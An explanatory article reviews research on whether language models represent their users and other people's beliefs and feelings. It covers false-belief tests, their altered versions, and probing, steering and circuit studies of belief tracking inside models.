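# Do language models build a model of the people they talk to, and can they predict human moods?

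## What it means to have a model of another person, and what would show it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations. Computer scientists and psychologists study whether these models represent their users, that is, whether the numbers inside a model encode who a person is, what they believe and how they feel. They also study how often the models get these things right.

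Suppose someone sends a chatbot this message: "My sister got the job. She doesn't know I applied too. Can you help me write her a card?" To answer well, the system would at least need to distinguish what the sister knows from what the writer knows, since a card that mentions the second application would reveal a secret. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others, and to predict behaviour from them, theory of mind. A careful reader would also guess that the writer is disappointed, or both pleased and disappointed, and would let that guess shape the reply while still focusing on the card. It would also help with the tone to know the writer's age and whether they have felt low for weeks, though the message isn't enough to tell whether they have. A language model's user model is everything it represents about the person it is talking to, whether true or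 false.

A system could also write a good card without a user model. Congratulation cards almost never mention the sender's own failed application, so a program that had only learned what such cards usually contain would leave it out anyway. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from distinguishing such a program from one that has a user model.

### From text to the next word

The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's list, drawing on the tokens that came before, and adds it to the list. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the layer's computation. These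 lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the program converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again.

This design has no part set aside for the user, and no number in the list is labeled "mood". A single number often changes with several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction, a particular combination of many numbers that rises and falls with the property they are studying.

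Pretraining, the first stage of training, could produce such a direction for a person's beliefs or feelings. In this stage, the developer repeatedly adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of mostly human writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that this task rewards inferring the writer's state of mind. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a network that infers those beliefs from the first half of a document will predict the second half better.

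Andreas illustrated the point with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated matched those authors' beliefs.

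The same reasoning applies to feelings. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, as Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated.

This argument about incentives has limits. Training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking a feeling only as far as the feeling changes the words, and a simpler cue in the wording may earn most of the same reward. Andreas claimed only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations. Chatbots also go through post-training, a later stage in which developers teach the model to play an assistant. Only measurement can show how much of what the model learned about writers in general carries over to the person it is talking to.

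### Three claims and the tests that bear on them

People who say a chatbot understands its user may mean any of three things: that it answers as if it understood the person, that a researcher can read information about the person from its activations, or that it uses that information to produce its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly sort the evidence about machine cognition into behaviour, representation and mechanism. Each claim can be true without the next, and each needs its own kind of test.

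In a written test, a researcher gives the system a short story or conversation and scores its replies. The material often comes from tests that psychologists devised for children, such as the false-belief task, which asks what someone will do or think when they believe something untrue. Written tests work on any system, including commercial ones whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect, and they allow a direct comparison with human scores. Their most common flaw is that a system can answer correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. The training data may have contained the test and its answers, or the wording of the story may point to the answer. Researchers therefore change a detail that should change the answer. For example, if the writer of the card adds that the sister saw the application on the kitchen table, the application is no longer a secret. A system that still treats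 it as one was probably following the usual pattern of such stories.

Written tests can also understate ability. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question, and a small language model because it cannot answer in the required format. Even a model that answers correctly about a person may not behave suitably towards them. Van Duijn and colleagues repeat an example from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in which someone who learns that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will predict rock and play paper, whereas a language model may predict rock and then play scissors. Partly for this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, warn that structured tests may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is.

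Researchers find out what the activations carry by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from them. To probe for users' age, they would collect messages from people whose age they know, run the messages through the model and record the activations h at one layer. They would then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates older writers from younger ones, and test the probe on messages not used in the fitting.

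A high probe score shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Whatever the activations hold about a particular user came from the conversation, and often the words alone would have been enough. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced activations with fixed word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence, and averaged them over a text, ignoring word order. These averages scored 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at telling apart twelve emotions in short stories that avoided naming the emotion. Language models did clearly better on several of the other tests that Barenholtz reran, so word averages don't fully account for what probes find in activations. But the result does mean that a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a wording-only baseline, the accuracy that can be reached from the words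 of the text without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the same case for probe scores in general.

A flexible enough probe can also learn to solve the task by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, therefore recommends keeping probes simple and repeating the test with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model holds the information. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that a simple probe misses.

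Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, since activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model. They take a direction v, for instance the average activations on messages from disappointed people minus the average on messages from contented ones. While the model processes a new message, they add a multiple of v to its activations, so that h becomes h + αv. If the reply to the request for a card becomes more consoling as α grows, the direction can influence the answer.

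The output may also change as expected for some other reason. Barez and colleagues point out that an added direction may shift several properties at once, or may work through pathways that do not correspond to any clean mechanism. A direction labeled "disappointment" might mostly carry gloomy vocabulary, and a reply full of gloomy words could be mistaken for a consoling one. A direction may also work on one kind of text and fail on another. A complementary test removes the direction and checks whether the reply gets worse. If it does, the model was probably relying on that information, but if it does not, a second copy may remain elsewhere in the model.

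The gap between carrying information and using it may matter in practice, because *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a user meant more reliably than they act on it. Evidence about use is the scarcest of the three kinds. Steering and removal require access to the model's insides, which restricts outside researchers mostly to small models and narrow tasks. The companies that build the largest models run such experiments on them, but van Duijn and colleagues note that the results are then hard to replicate independently.

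### Representing a person and being right about them

All three claims could be true of a system that is wrong about its user. Suppose the writer of the card is a man, but the model's activations encode "woman" and the model words the card accordingly. The model would then be using a false user model.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. One of Harding's examples is a sentence in which a doctor tells a patient that "she" was unwell. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, interprets "she" as the patient, but if the pronoun is changed to "he", it picks the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male, although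 the sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that criteria for representation can omit Harding's third condition. On either view, evidence that a user model exists does not show that it is accurate.

A correct guess also proves little about what a system represents. Most people who lose a job to their sister probably feel some disappointment, so a system that always guessed disappointment would often be right while representing nothing about this writer. Researchers need facts about real people to judge whether a system's guesses are accurate. To show that it knows something about a particular person, they also need to show that its guesses are more accurate than a guess that would suit anybody in the same position.

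### Beliefs, traits, emotions and moods

The facts researchers need depend on what they are asking about. A belief is about something and is true or false, such as the sister's belief that nobody else in the family applied. A lasting trait, such as native language or a tendency to worry, changes slowly if at all, and researchers can check it against a record or a questionnaire.

Emotions pass more quickly. Like beliefs, they are about something, since people are angry with someone or relieved that something did not happen. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* traces them to how a person appraises events, whether or not the appraisal is accurate. A man is proud of saving a child from drowning because he believes he saved the child. It seems to follow that a system that misses the belief will often miss the emotion. If the writer of the card thinks the sister got the job through a friend,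 resentment becomes a better guess than plain disappointment.

Mood lasts longer than emotion, for hours or even days according to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, and usually has no particular object. The writer might be in a flat mood that began well before the sister's news. Mood is also harder to see from outside. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a review of brain-recording studies, describes emotion as showing mostly in the face, and mood as hidden from others or visible in posture. A chatbot that receives only typed text can't see the writer's face or posture.

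Psychologists often place both emotions and moods on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant the state is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. According to *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, elation is high on both scales, sadness is low on both, anger combines high arousal with low valence, and calm combines low arousal with high valence. The scales let a researcher measure how far off a prediction was instead of only marking it right or wrong. They also lose detail, since anger and distress both rate as high arousal and low valence. *Conscious experience and emotion* reports that some psychologists doubt arousal is a basic dimension. It also holds that a person is always in some such state, even if a neutral one. If so, it makes sense to ask for a rating at any moment, even when nothing has just happened.

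A self-report is a person's own rating of what they feel. It differs from an observer's judgement, which matters when measuring accuracy. An observer can read the message about the card and decide that its writer is disappointed. A system that agrees with the observer has read the text as another person would, but the writer may have felt something else. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people can misjudge what they feel or prefer not to say. When people rate a longer period, how long a feeling lasted hardly affects the rating, an effect psychologists call duration neglect. Someone's rating for the past week can therefore differ from the average of the daily ratings they would have given.

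## Written tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs

Beliefs are easier to test than feelings or moods, because the writer of a test story decides what each character has seen and therefore what each one should believe. Psychologists have used such stories with children for more than forty years, and most tests of theory of mind in language models derive from them.

### The false-belief task

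Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983, in a study of children aged three to nine. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The researcher asks the child, who knows about the move, where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, which four- and five-year-olds often give. A child who answers from her own knowledge will say the drawer.

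Another version uses a misleading label instead of a move. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example that researchers have tried on language models. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate" and she cannot see inside. Sam reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is made of transparent plastic, Sam can see the popcorn, so the right answer changes to "popcorn" even though most of the wording stays the same. A system that has only learned that characters in such stories believe the label will still answer "chocolate".

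*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out that a system could also pass without tracking a belief by presuming that the main character will be wrong. Careful studies therefore include true-belief stories, in which the character knows the facts.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the task requires more than theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000), who wanted psychologists to stop using it as a test of theory of mind, pointed out that the child has to follow two characters, remember where the chocolate was and where it is now, and notice that the question is about where someone *will* look, not where she *should* look.

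### The first results, 2022 to 2024

In an early study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues reported that GPT-3, like the people tested, was more likely to name the object's original location if the character had not seen it move. However, the model's predictions did not fully account for the effect in people.

Michal Kosinski announced much stronger results in February 2023. To make sure that the stories were not in the models' training data, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new ones, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Half involved a moved object and half a misleading label. Kosinski compared 11 models with published results for children. Hu and colleagues report as the main finding that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. Li and colleagues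 instead cite 93% for the older GPT-3.5, which they compare with nine-year-olds. The two figures probably come from different versions of the study, which went through several before it was published in November 2024. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

Tomer Ullman responded within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes that should reverse the answer, such as making the container transparent, showing the label to someone who cannot read, or having a trusted friend say beforehand what is inside. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave 95% probability to the answer on the label. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's objection that Ullman had picked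 only two of the forty tasks. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then applied Ullman's changes more systematically. On the transparent-container stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

That score shows that the models followed the label, but not why. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the missing inference by spelling out one at a time. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times.

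| What the story about the transparent container says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |

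Explaining transparency had no effect, but GPT-4 did better when told that the character recognized the contents. The last row suggests that this was not mainly because the sentence was longer. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface features of familiar stories, since their altered stories were no closer to the originals than Ullman's were. They also say that the model lacked robust theory of mind, because knowing that people recognize what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind.

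Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison from this period in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B five kinds of test, 15 times each, and recruited 1,907 people across all their experiments. On ordinary false-belief stories, nearly all the people and models got nearly everything right. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints, and explaining why characters in short stories lie, bluff or misunderstand each other.

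GPT-4 did worse than people on the faux pas test, which uses stories where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 answered that the friend would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat the human participants on this one.

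Follow-up experiments reversed the ranking. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. They then wrote new stories in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, or implied nothing either way. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B answered both new kinds of story the same way, so its high score probably came from always saying that the speaker did not know, which earned full marks on the original test.

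### Results for newer models

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and a Claude model with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them passed the classic moved-object stories, except that Grok-3-mini made one error on a question about what one character believes another believes.

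De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because the originals are public and may be in the training data. The newer models had little trouble with most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed on. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 all recognized that a man who finds a see-through shoe box full of toys believes it contains toys, whatever the label says. Grok-3-mini got half marks on that question. Claude did worse on several of these stories with reasoning switched off. In one, a man puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes", and Claude answered that he would believe his own label, but corrected itself when asked why.

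The models still failed two stories almost every time. In one, Adu leaves a flower *on* a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is at school, and Adu comes back into the room. Every model said "chest", but De Haan and colleagues count "suitcase" as correct because the flower is in plain view. They suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. But the story never says that Adu looks around, and "chest" is a defensible answer for the moment he walks in. Without human scores for these stories, it is hard to say how much the failures mean.

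The benchmark figures that de Haan and colleagues take from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) show a clearer weakness. On reworded stories about moved objects, OpenAI's o1-preview was right about every false belief but only 36% of true ones. For o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. Testing only false beliefs would therefore have made both models look nearly perfect. They seem to have tended to assume that the character was wrong, much as LLaMA2-70B tended to assume ignorance. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, had the opposite problem, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

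GPT-5 did very well on a task designed to test adults for the curse of knowledge, a bias in which knowing where an object really is can affect people's estimates of where someone else will look for it. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave about 100% probability to the container where the character would believe the object to be, and 0% to its true location, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o was erratic, and in some answers it gave 100% to whichever container now stood where the correct one had been.

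GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so even these results are for a model more than a year older than those in use in December 2026.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

All of these tests score the answer to a question about a belief. A person who understands what someone else believes can usually also use that understanding without being prompted. SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, examines the difference between inferring a mental state when asked and applying it when not asked. With the popcorn story, for example, a tester could ask what Sam thinks is in the bag, or could say only that Sam dislikes chocolate and ask whether she will buy it. The answer to the second question depends on Sam's belief, even though the tester doesn't ask about it.

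Riemer and colleagues use the term *literal theory of mind* for predicting what another agent will do, and *functional theory of mind* for adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. In people the two usually go together, so a psychologist can treat a correct answer as a sign of both. Hu and colleagues cite early evidence of a gap between the two in language models, a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social situations but struggled to turn them into suitable actions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a related objection, that the benchmarks assume a self-consistency that language models lack.

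*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed recent test of acting on a prediction. In the study, 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of four language models played repeated games against computer opponents. The human players believed they were facing another person.

In each of the inspection game's 150 rounds, the player, as an employee, chose whether to work or shirk, and a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The program tracked the player's habits and accounted for how its own past moves would affect what the player expected. To do well, the player had to anticipate an opponent that was anticipating them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 and a DeepSeek chat model earned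 0.359, and both shirked in at least 95% of rounds.

Sohail and colleagues then asked the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1 rose to 0.556, level with people, and DeepSeek to 0.502. This looks like the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, in which a model can make a useful prediction but does not do so unless told to. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when asked to predict, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so some of the benefit may have come just from breaking up a rigid pattern of play.

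The other game was rock-paper-scissors, but the models saw neutral letters instead of the names of the three moves. Each opponent played 40 rounds at one of three levels of sophistication, defined by how many steps ahead it reasoned about the other player. GPT-5 scored above the human average at every level. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and DeepSeek did much worse. Asking DeepSeek to predict first reduced this decline but did not raise its overall score.

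GPT-5's lead over people should be given less weight because the models saw a written record of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to rely on memory and had three seconds to move. The opponents also followed fixed rules, so a player could exploit their patterns without attributing any beliefs to them. Still, the failure to play paper against someone who always plays rock does not seem to be typical of GPT-5.

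### Matching people's answers and matching how they reach them

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from an ambiguity in the question. It can mean whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, or whether it uses a similar computation to infer it. Both sides can be right, because most of the positive findings concern the answers, while critics such as Ullman change the stories to expose differences in the computation.

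Hu and colleagues compare a language model that passes these tests to a robot that passes the mirror test. An animal with a red dot on its forehead passes the mirror test if it reaches for its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognized itself, or that children pass the test in the same way.

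Hu and colleagues' examples from language models are less contrived. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer "kitchen" just because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a commercial model on the stories it failed, which would raise its score without changing how it works, so Hu and colleagues prefer tests on openly available models that stay fixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) likewise criticizes the field for drawing general conclusions from a handful of closed models.

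Strachan and colleagues made the main reply to Ullman's argument by giving the altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations, which Ullman had assumed would be trivial for humans. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, accept the point and recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. A reader who understands beliefs can still fail an altered story by not thinking about a detail such as transparent plastic.

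This reply weakens the critics' argument but doesn't refute it. Many people also fail altered stories, so failing one doesn't prove a lack of theory of mind. But Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than people on the same stories, and models and people may fail for different reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that models match or beat people's scores using different methods. The hard part of the Maxi story for people is setting aside what they know themselves. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no perspective of its own may not face that difficulty, which would fit the finding that GPT-5 does not show the curse of knowledge. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical descriptions of strategy to the rock-paper-scissors games and found that different ones best described people and GPT-5. Studies of activations, covered in the next section, give more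 direct evidence about the computation. One of them, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), found that models solve false-belief stories partly with general machinery for detecting that a representation no longer matches the world, which also responds to an outdated photograph.

### From invented characters to the person typing

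The stories about the fictional Sam, Maxi and Adu contain everything relevant to their beliefs, usually within a few sentences, and each story's writer decided the right answer in advance. People chatting with a language model rarely list what they have and have not seen. The woman writing a card to her sister, for example, does not explain that the sister would be upset to learn of the second application, and nobody asks the model what each of them knows.

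High scores on these tests therefore show that a model can work out what follows from stated facts about who saw what. A model probably needs this ability to follow a user's account of a quarrel or a secret, and the failures of 2023 gave good reason to doubt that models had it reliably. Newer models have removed much of that doubt for short, clear stories, although the true-belief results show that some of them overcorrected. The games are closer to conversation because the model deals with the other party directly, but that party was a program with two or three possible moves.

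The right answer may also change when the character is a real person. Strachan and colleagues marked GPT-4 down for saying it was unclear whether Lisa knew about the curtains. That answer is too cautious for a story written to contain a faux pas. But if a user described the same visit and asked whether her friend had meant to hurt her, "it isn't clear" might be the most accurate reply, and only the friend could settle the question.

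## How models keep track of beliefs internally

A correct answer about Maxi's chocolate doesn't show whether a model kept track of what he saw, so some researchers look for evidence in its activations. Many of them study attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, so a researcher can read, replace or switch off one at a time.

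### Reading a character's belief from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in two small chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues ended each version with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained two probes for each head, one to predict whether the statement was true in the story and one to predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view.

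Probes could read the true state of the story from many attention heads in Mistral-7B. They could not read Noor's belief from most heads, but they were more than 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers. A probe that only counted words would probably do badly here, because no single phrase gives the answer. For example, if Noor does not see the swap, she will reject the statement about almond milk but accept the one about oat milk.

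Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads to see whether the models used this information. Without steering, Mistral-7B judged 95% of true beliefs and 33% of false ones correctly. Pushing the activations towards "true for Noor" changed almost nothing. Pushing them towards "true for Noor but false in the story" raised the false-belief score to 66% and lowered the true-belief score to 85%. The share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so it got better at telling the two cases apart. DeepSeek-7B's false-belief score also rose, from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right only went from 37% to 38%, so steering seems mostly to have replaced one bias with another in that model.

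In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models, using stories from the same collection. Six were versions of Meta's Llama-2 and six were from Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. Probes could read the true state of the story with 95% accuracy even from the smallest Pythia. Accuracy was lower for characters' beliefs, at about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Larger models generally did better. Post-training raised accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points in the smaller models but made little difference to the largest Llama-2.

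The largest of these probes had more than 16,000 parameters, so Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the test with random labels, and accuracy fell to chance. When they compressed the activations into far fewer numbers before probing, the probes kept most of their accuracy.

However, the representations were sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens, or an irrelevant statement from another story, made the character's belief harder to read. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped, but it also made the belief harder to read. Accuracy improved only with a statement of the character's initial belief. The same changes hardly affected the probes for the true state.

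Bortoletto and colleagues could often correct the models' wrong answers. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers, then added the resulting direction to its activations while it answered new questions. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. On a harder task, inferring a belief from what the character does, it rose from 31% to 87%, even though the direction came from the easier task. They interpret this direction as taking another agent's perspective. It may be less specific, since they built it by contrasting right answers with wrong ones. It also improved answers about control stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play.

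### Following one story through a model

Probing and steering show that a belief is present and can affect the answer, but not how the model works out that belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly using Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer Meta model from 2024. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

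The model first labels the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names mark Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, and those at the containers do the same for the bottle and the cup. By layers 33 to 38, the model has copied these labels to the words for the drinks. The activations at "coffee" then hold "second character" and "second container", along with coffee's own label, "second drink".

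The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the final token, where the model produces its answer. Attention heads there compare these labels with the ones stored at each drink, find the match at "coffee", and retrieve the label "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this operation a lookback. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token holds that label but not yet the word "coffee". A second lookback, between layers 52 and 56, uses the label to retrieve the word.

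The best evidence for this account is a mistake that Prakash and colleagues induced. They took the activations at the final token of a different story, where the answer was tea and tea was the first drink mentioned, and put them into the story about Bob and Carla. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 tests. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the wrong answer for both stories. The inserted activations must have carried the information "first drink", and beer is the first drink in Bob and Carla's story. A model that only matched the wording of familiar stories would be unlikely to make this mistake.

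The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup, because he did not see Carla fill it. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer becomes "coffee", and the model needs one more lookback to produce it. The sentence about who can see whom creates a marker, which the model uses at later tokens, between layers 24 and 31, to retrieve information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what this information is, though it may be her label.

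The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But they analyzed only short stories that a model had answered questions about correctly, so their explanation doesn't cover wrong answers. Most of the steps also have little to do with minds, since the same labels and lookbacks would work for remembering which tool is in which box. Earlier researchers had found similar labels in models that were only keeping track of objects.

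### Outdated beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues later tested directly whether models use special machinery for beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model from 2024, and repeated some of the tests on Google's Gemma-2-27B.

The researchers used three kinds of problem. In a belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The third kind is a few lines of Python code with no people or places. The program makes a list called *a*, makes *b* either a copy of *a* or another name for the same list, and then changes an item in *a*. The model has to say what *b* now contains, which is the old item if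 *b* is a copy and the new item otherwise.

Each problem has a matching version in which nothing is out of date, because Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the move, or *b* is only another name. Sahin and colleagues paired prompts and tested each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time. They replaced the head's output at the final token with its output from the paired prompt and measured how far this shifted the answer.

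Some pairs of stories had the same right answer for different reasons. For example, in one story Alice misses the truck's move away from Elm Avenue, and in the other she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would go to Elm Avenue in both. Transplanting a head from the first story into the second should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. If it carries "this belief is out of date", the transplant should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer in both stories.

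Heads of the second kind did exist, mostly in layers 29 to 35. They detect what Sahin and colleagues call divergence, when a representation no longer matches the world. Tests on other pairs, in which only the answer differed, revealed a largely separate group of heads in layers 36 to 46 that retrieves the answer. When both divergence and the answer differed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98. In Gemma-2-27B, the divergence heads also came before the answer heads, and the correlation was almost the same.

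The pattern of divergence heads was similar in all three kinds of problem. Across the whole model, the heads' effects on belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photograph stories and at 0.87 with their effects on code. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 divergence heads identified from belief stories, using directions from each kind of problem. The table gives the size of each effect relative to the effect of the direction from the same kind of problem.

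| Source of the direction | Effect on belief questions | Effect on photograph questions | Effect on code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A direction calculated from photographs changed answers about Alice slightly more than one calculated from beliefs, and one calculated from code had three-quarters of the effect. The effect nearly vanished when Sahin and colleagues shuffled these directions among the 22 heads. Transfer was much weaker to code and from code to photographs, so the three tasks share part of their mechanism but probably not all of it.

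Sahin and colleagues also tested how the first group of heads influences the second, the retrieval heads. They added the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories to the model's activations before the retrieval heads act. On true-belief stories, this made the retrieval heads attend more to the truck's old location than its new one. Subtracting the difference on false-belief stories had the opposite effect. The model's answers changed much less often than its attention did. It switched to the other location in 31% of true-belief stories and only 5% of false-belief ones. Restoring the retrieval heads' original search signals undid 58% of the average shift in the model's preference on true-belief stories and 21% on false-belief ones, so the model probably has other routes to the answer.

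A "divergence" head might only be signaling "pick the first", because the stories always mention the outdated location first. In code, Sahin and colleagues could vary divergence and position separately. In one set of programs, the heads' outputs depended much more on whether *b* was a copy than on the item's position. In a second set, they were more strongly associated with position. But when the researchers compared programs in which the answer was at the same position, transplanting the heads still changed the model's preference by a similar amount.

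These results are evidence against the idea that the model has only memorized stories about people who leave the room, since memorizing them would not help with Python. They don't rule out a more abstract template, because every problem contained a single change and two candidate answers. It is also not known whether the same heads matter in more complicated stories, such as the deliberately difficult ones that Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated, on which GPT-4o scored 9%.

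### Whether a general mechanism can be a theory of mind

Some readers will conclude that these models have no theory of mind. If much the same heads handle Alice's belief and a list in a Python program, which has no point of view, then passing the false-belief task may show only that a model can tell when a record is out of date. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* had already raised the possibility in 2022 that the task is not a valid test of theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the models "also perform mentalizing", that is, reason about mental states as such. They expect their result to carry over to other questions about minds only where the answer depends on a mismatch between two states of affairs. Working out what someone wants may require something else.

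The opposing argument is that theory of mind is an ability, and an ability doesn't need dedicated parts. People use ordinary memory to keep track of what their friends have heard, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand their friends. If a general mechanism uses what Alice saw to correctly predict where she will go, it meets the definition.

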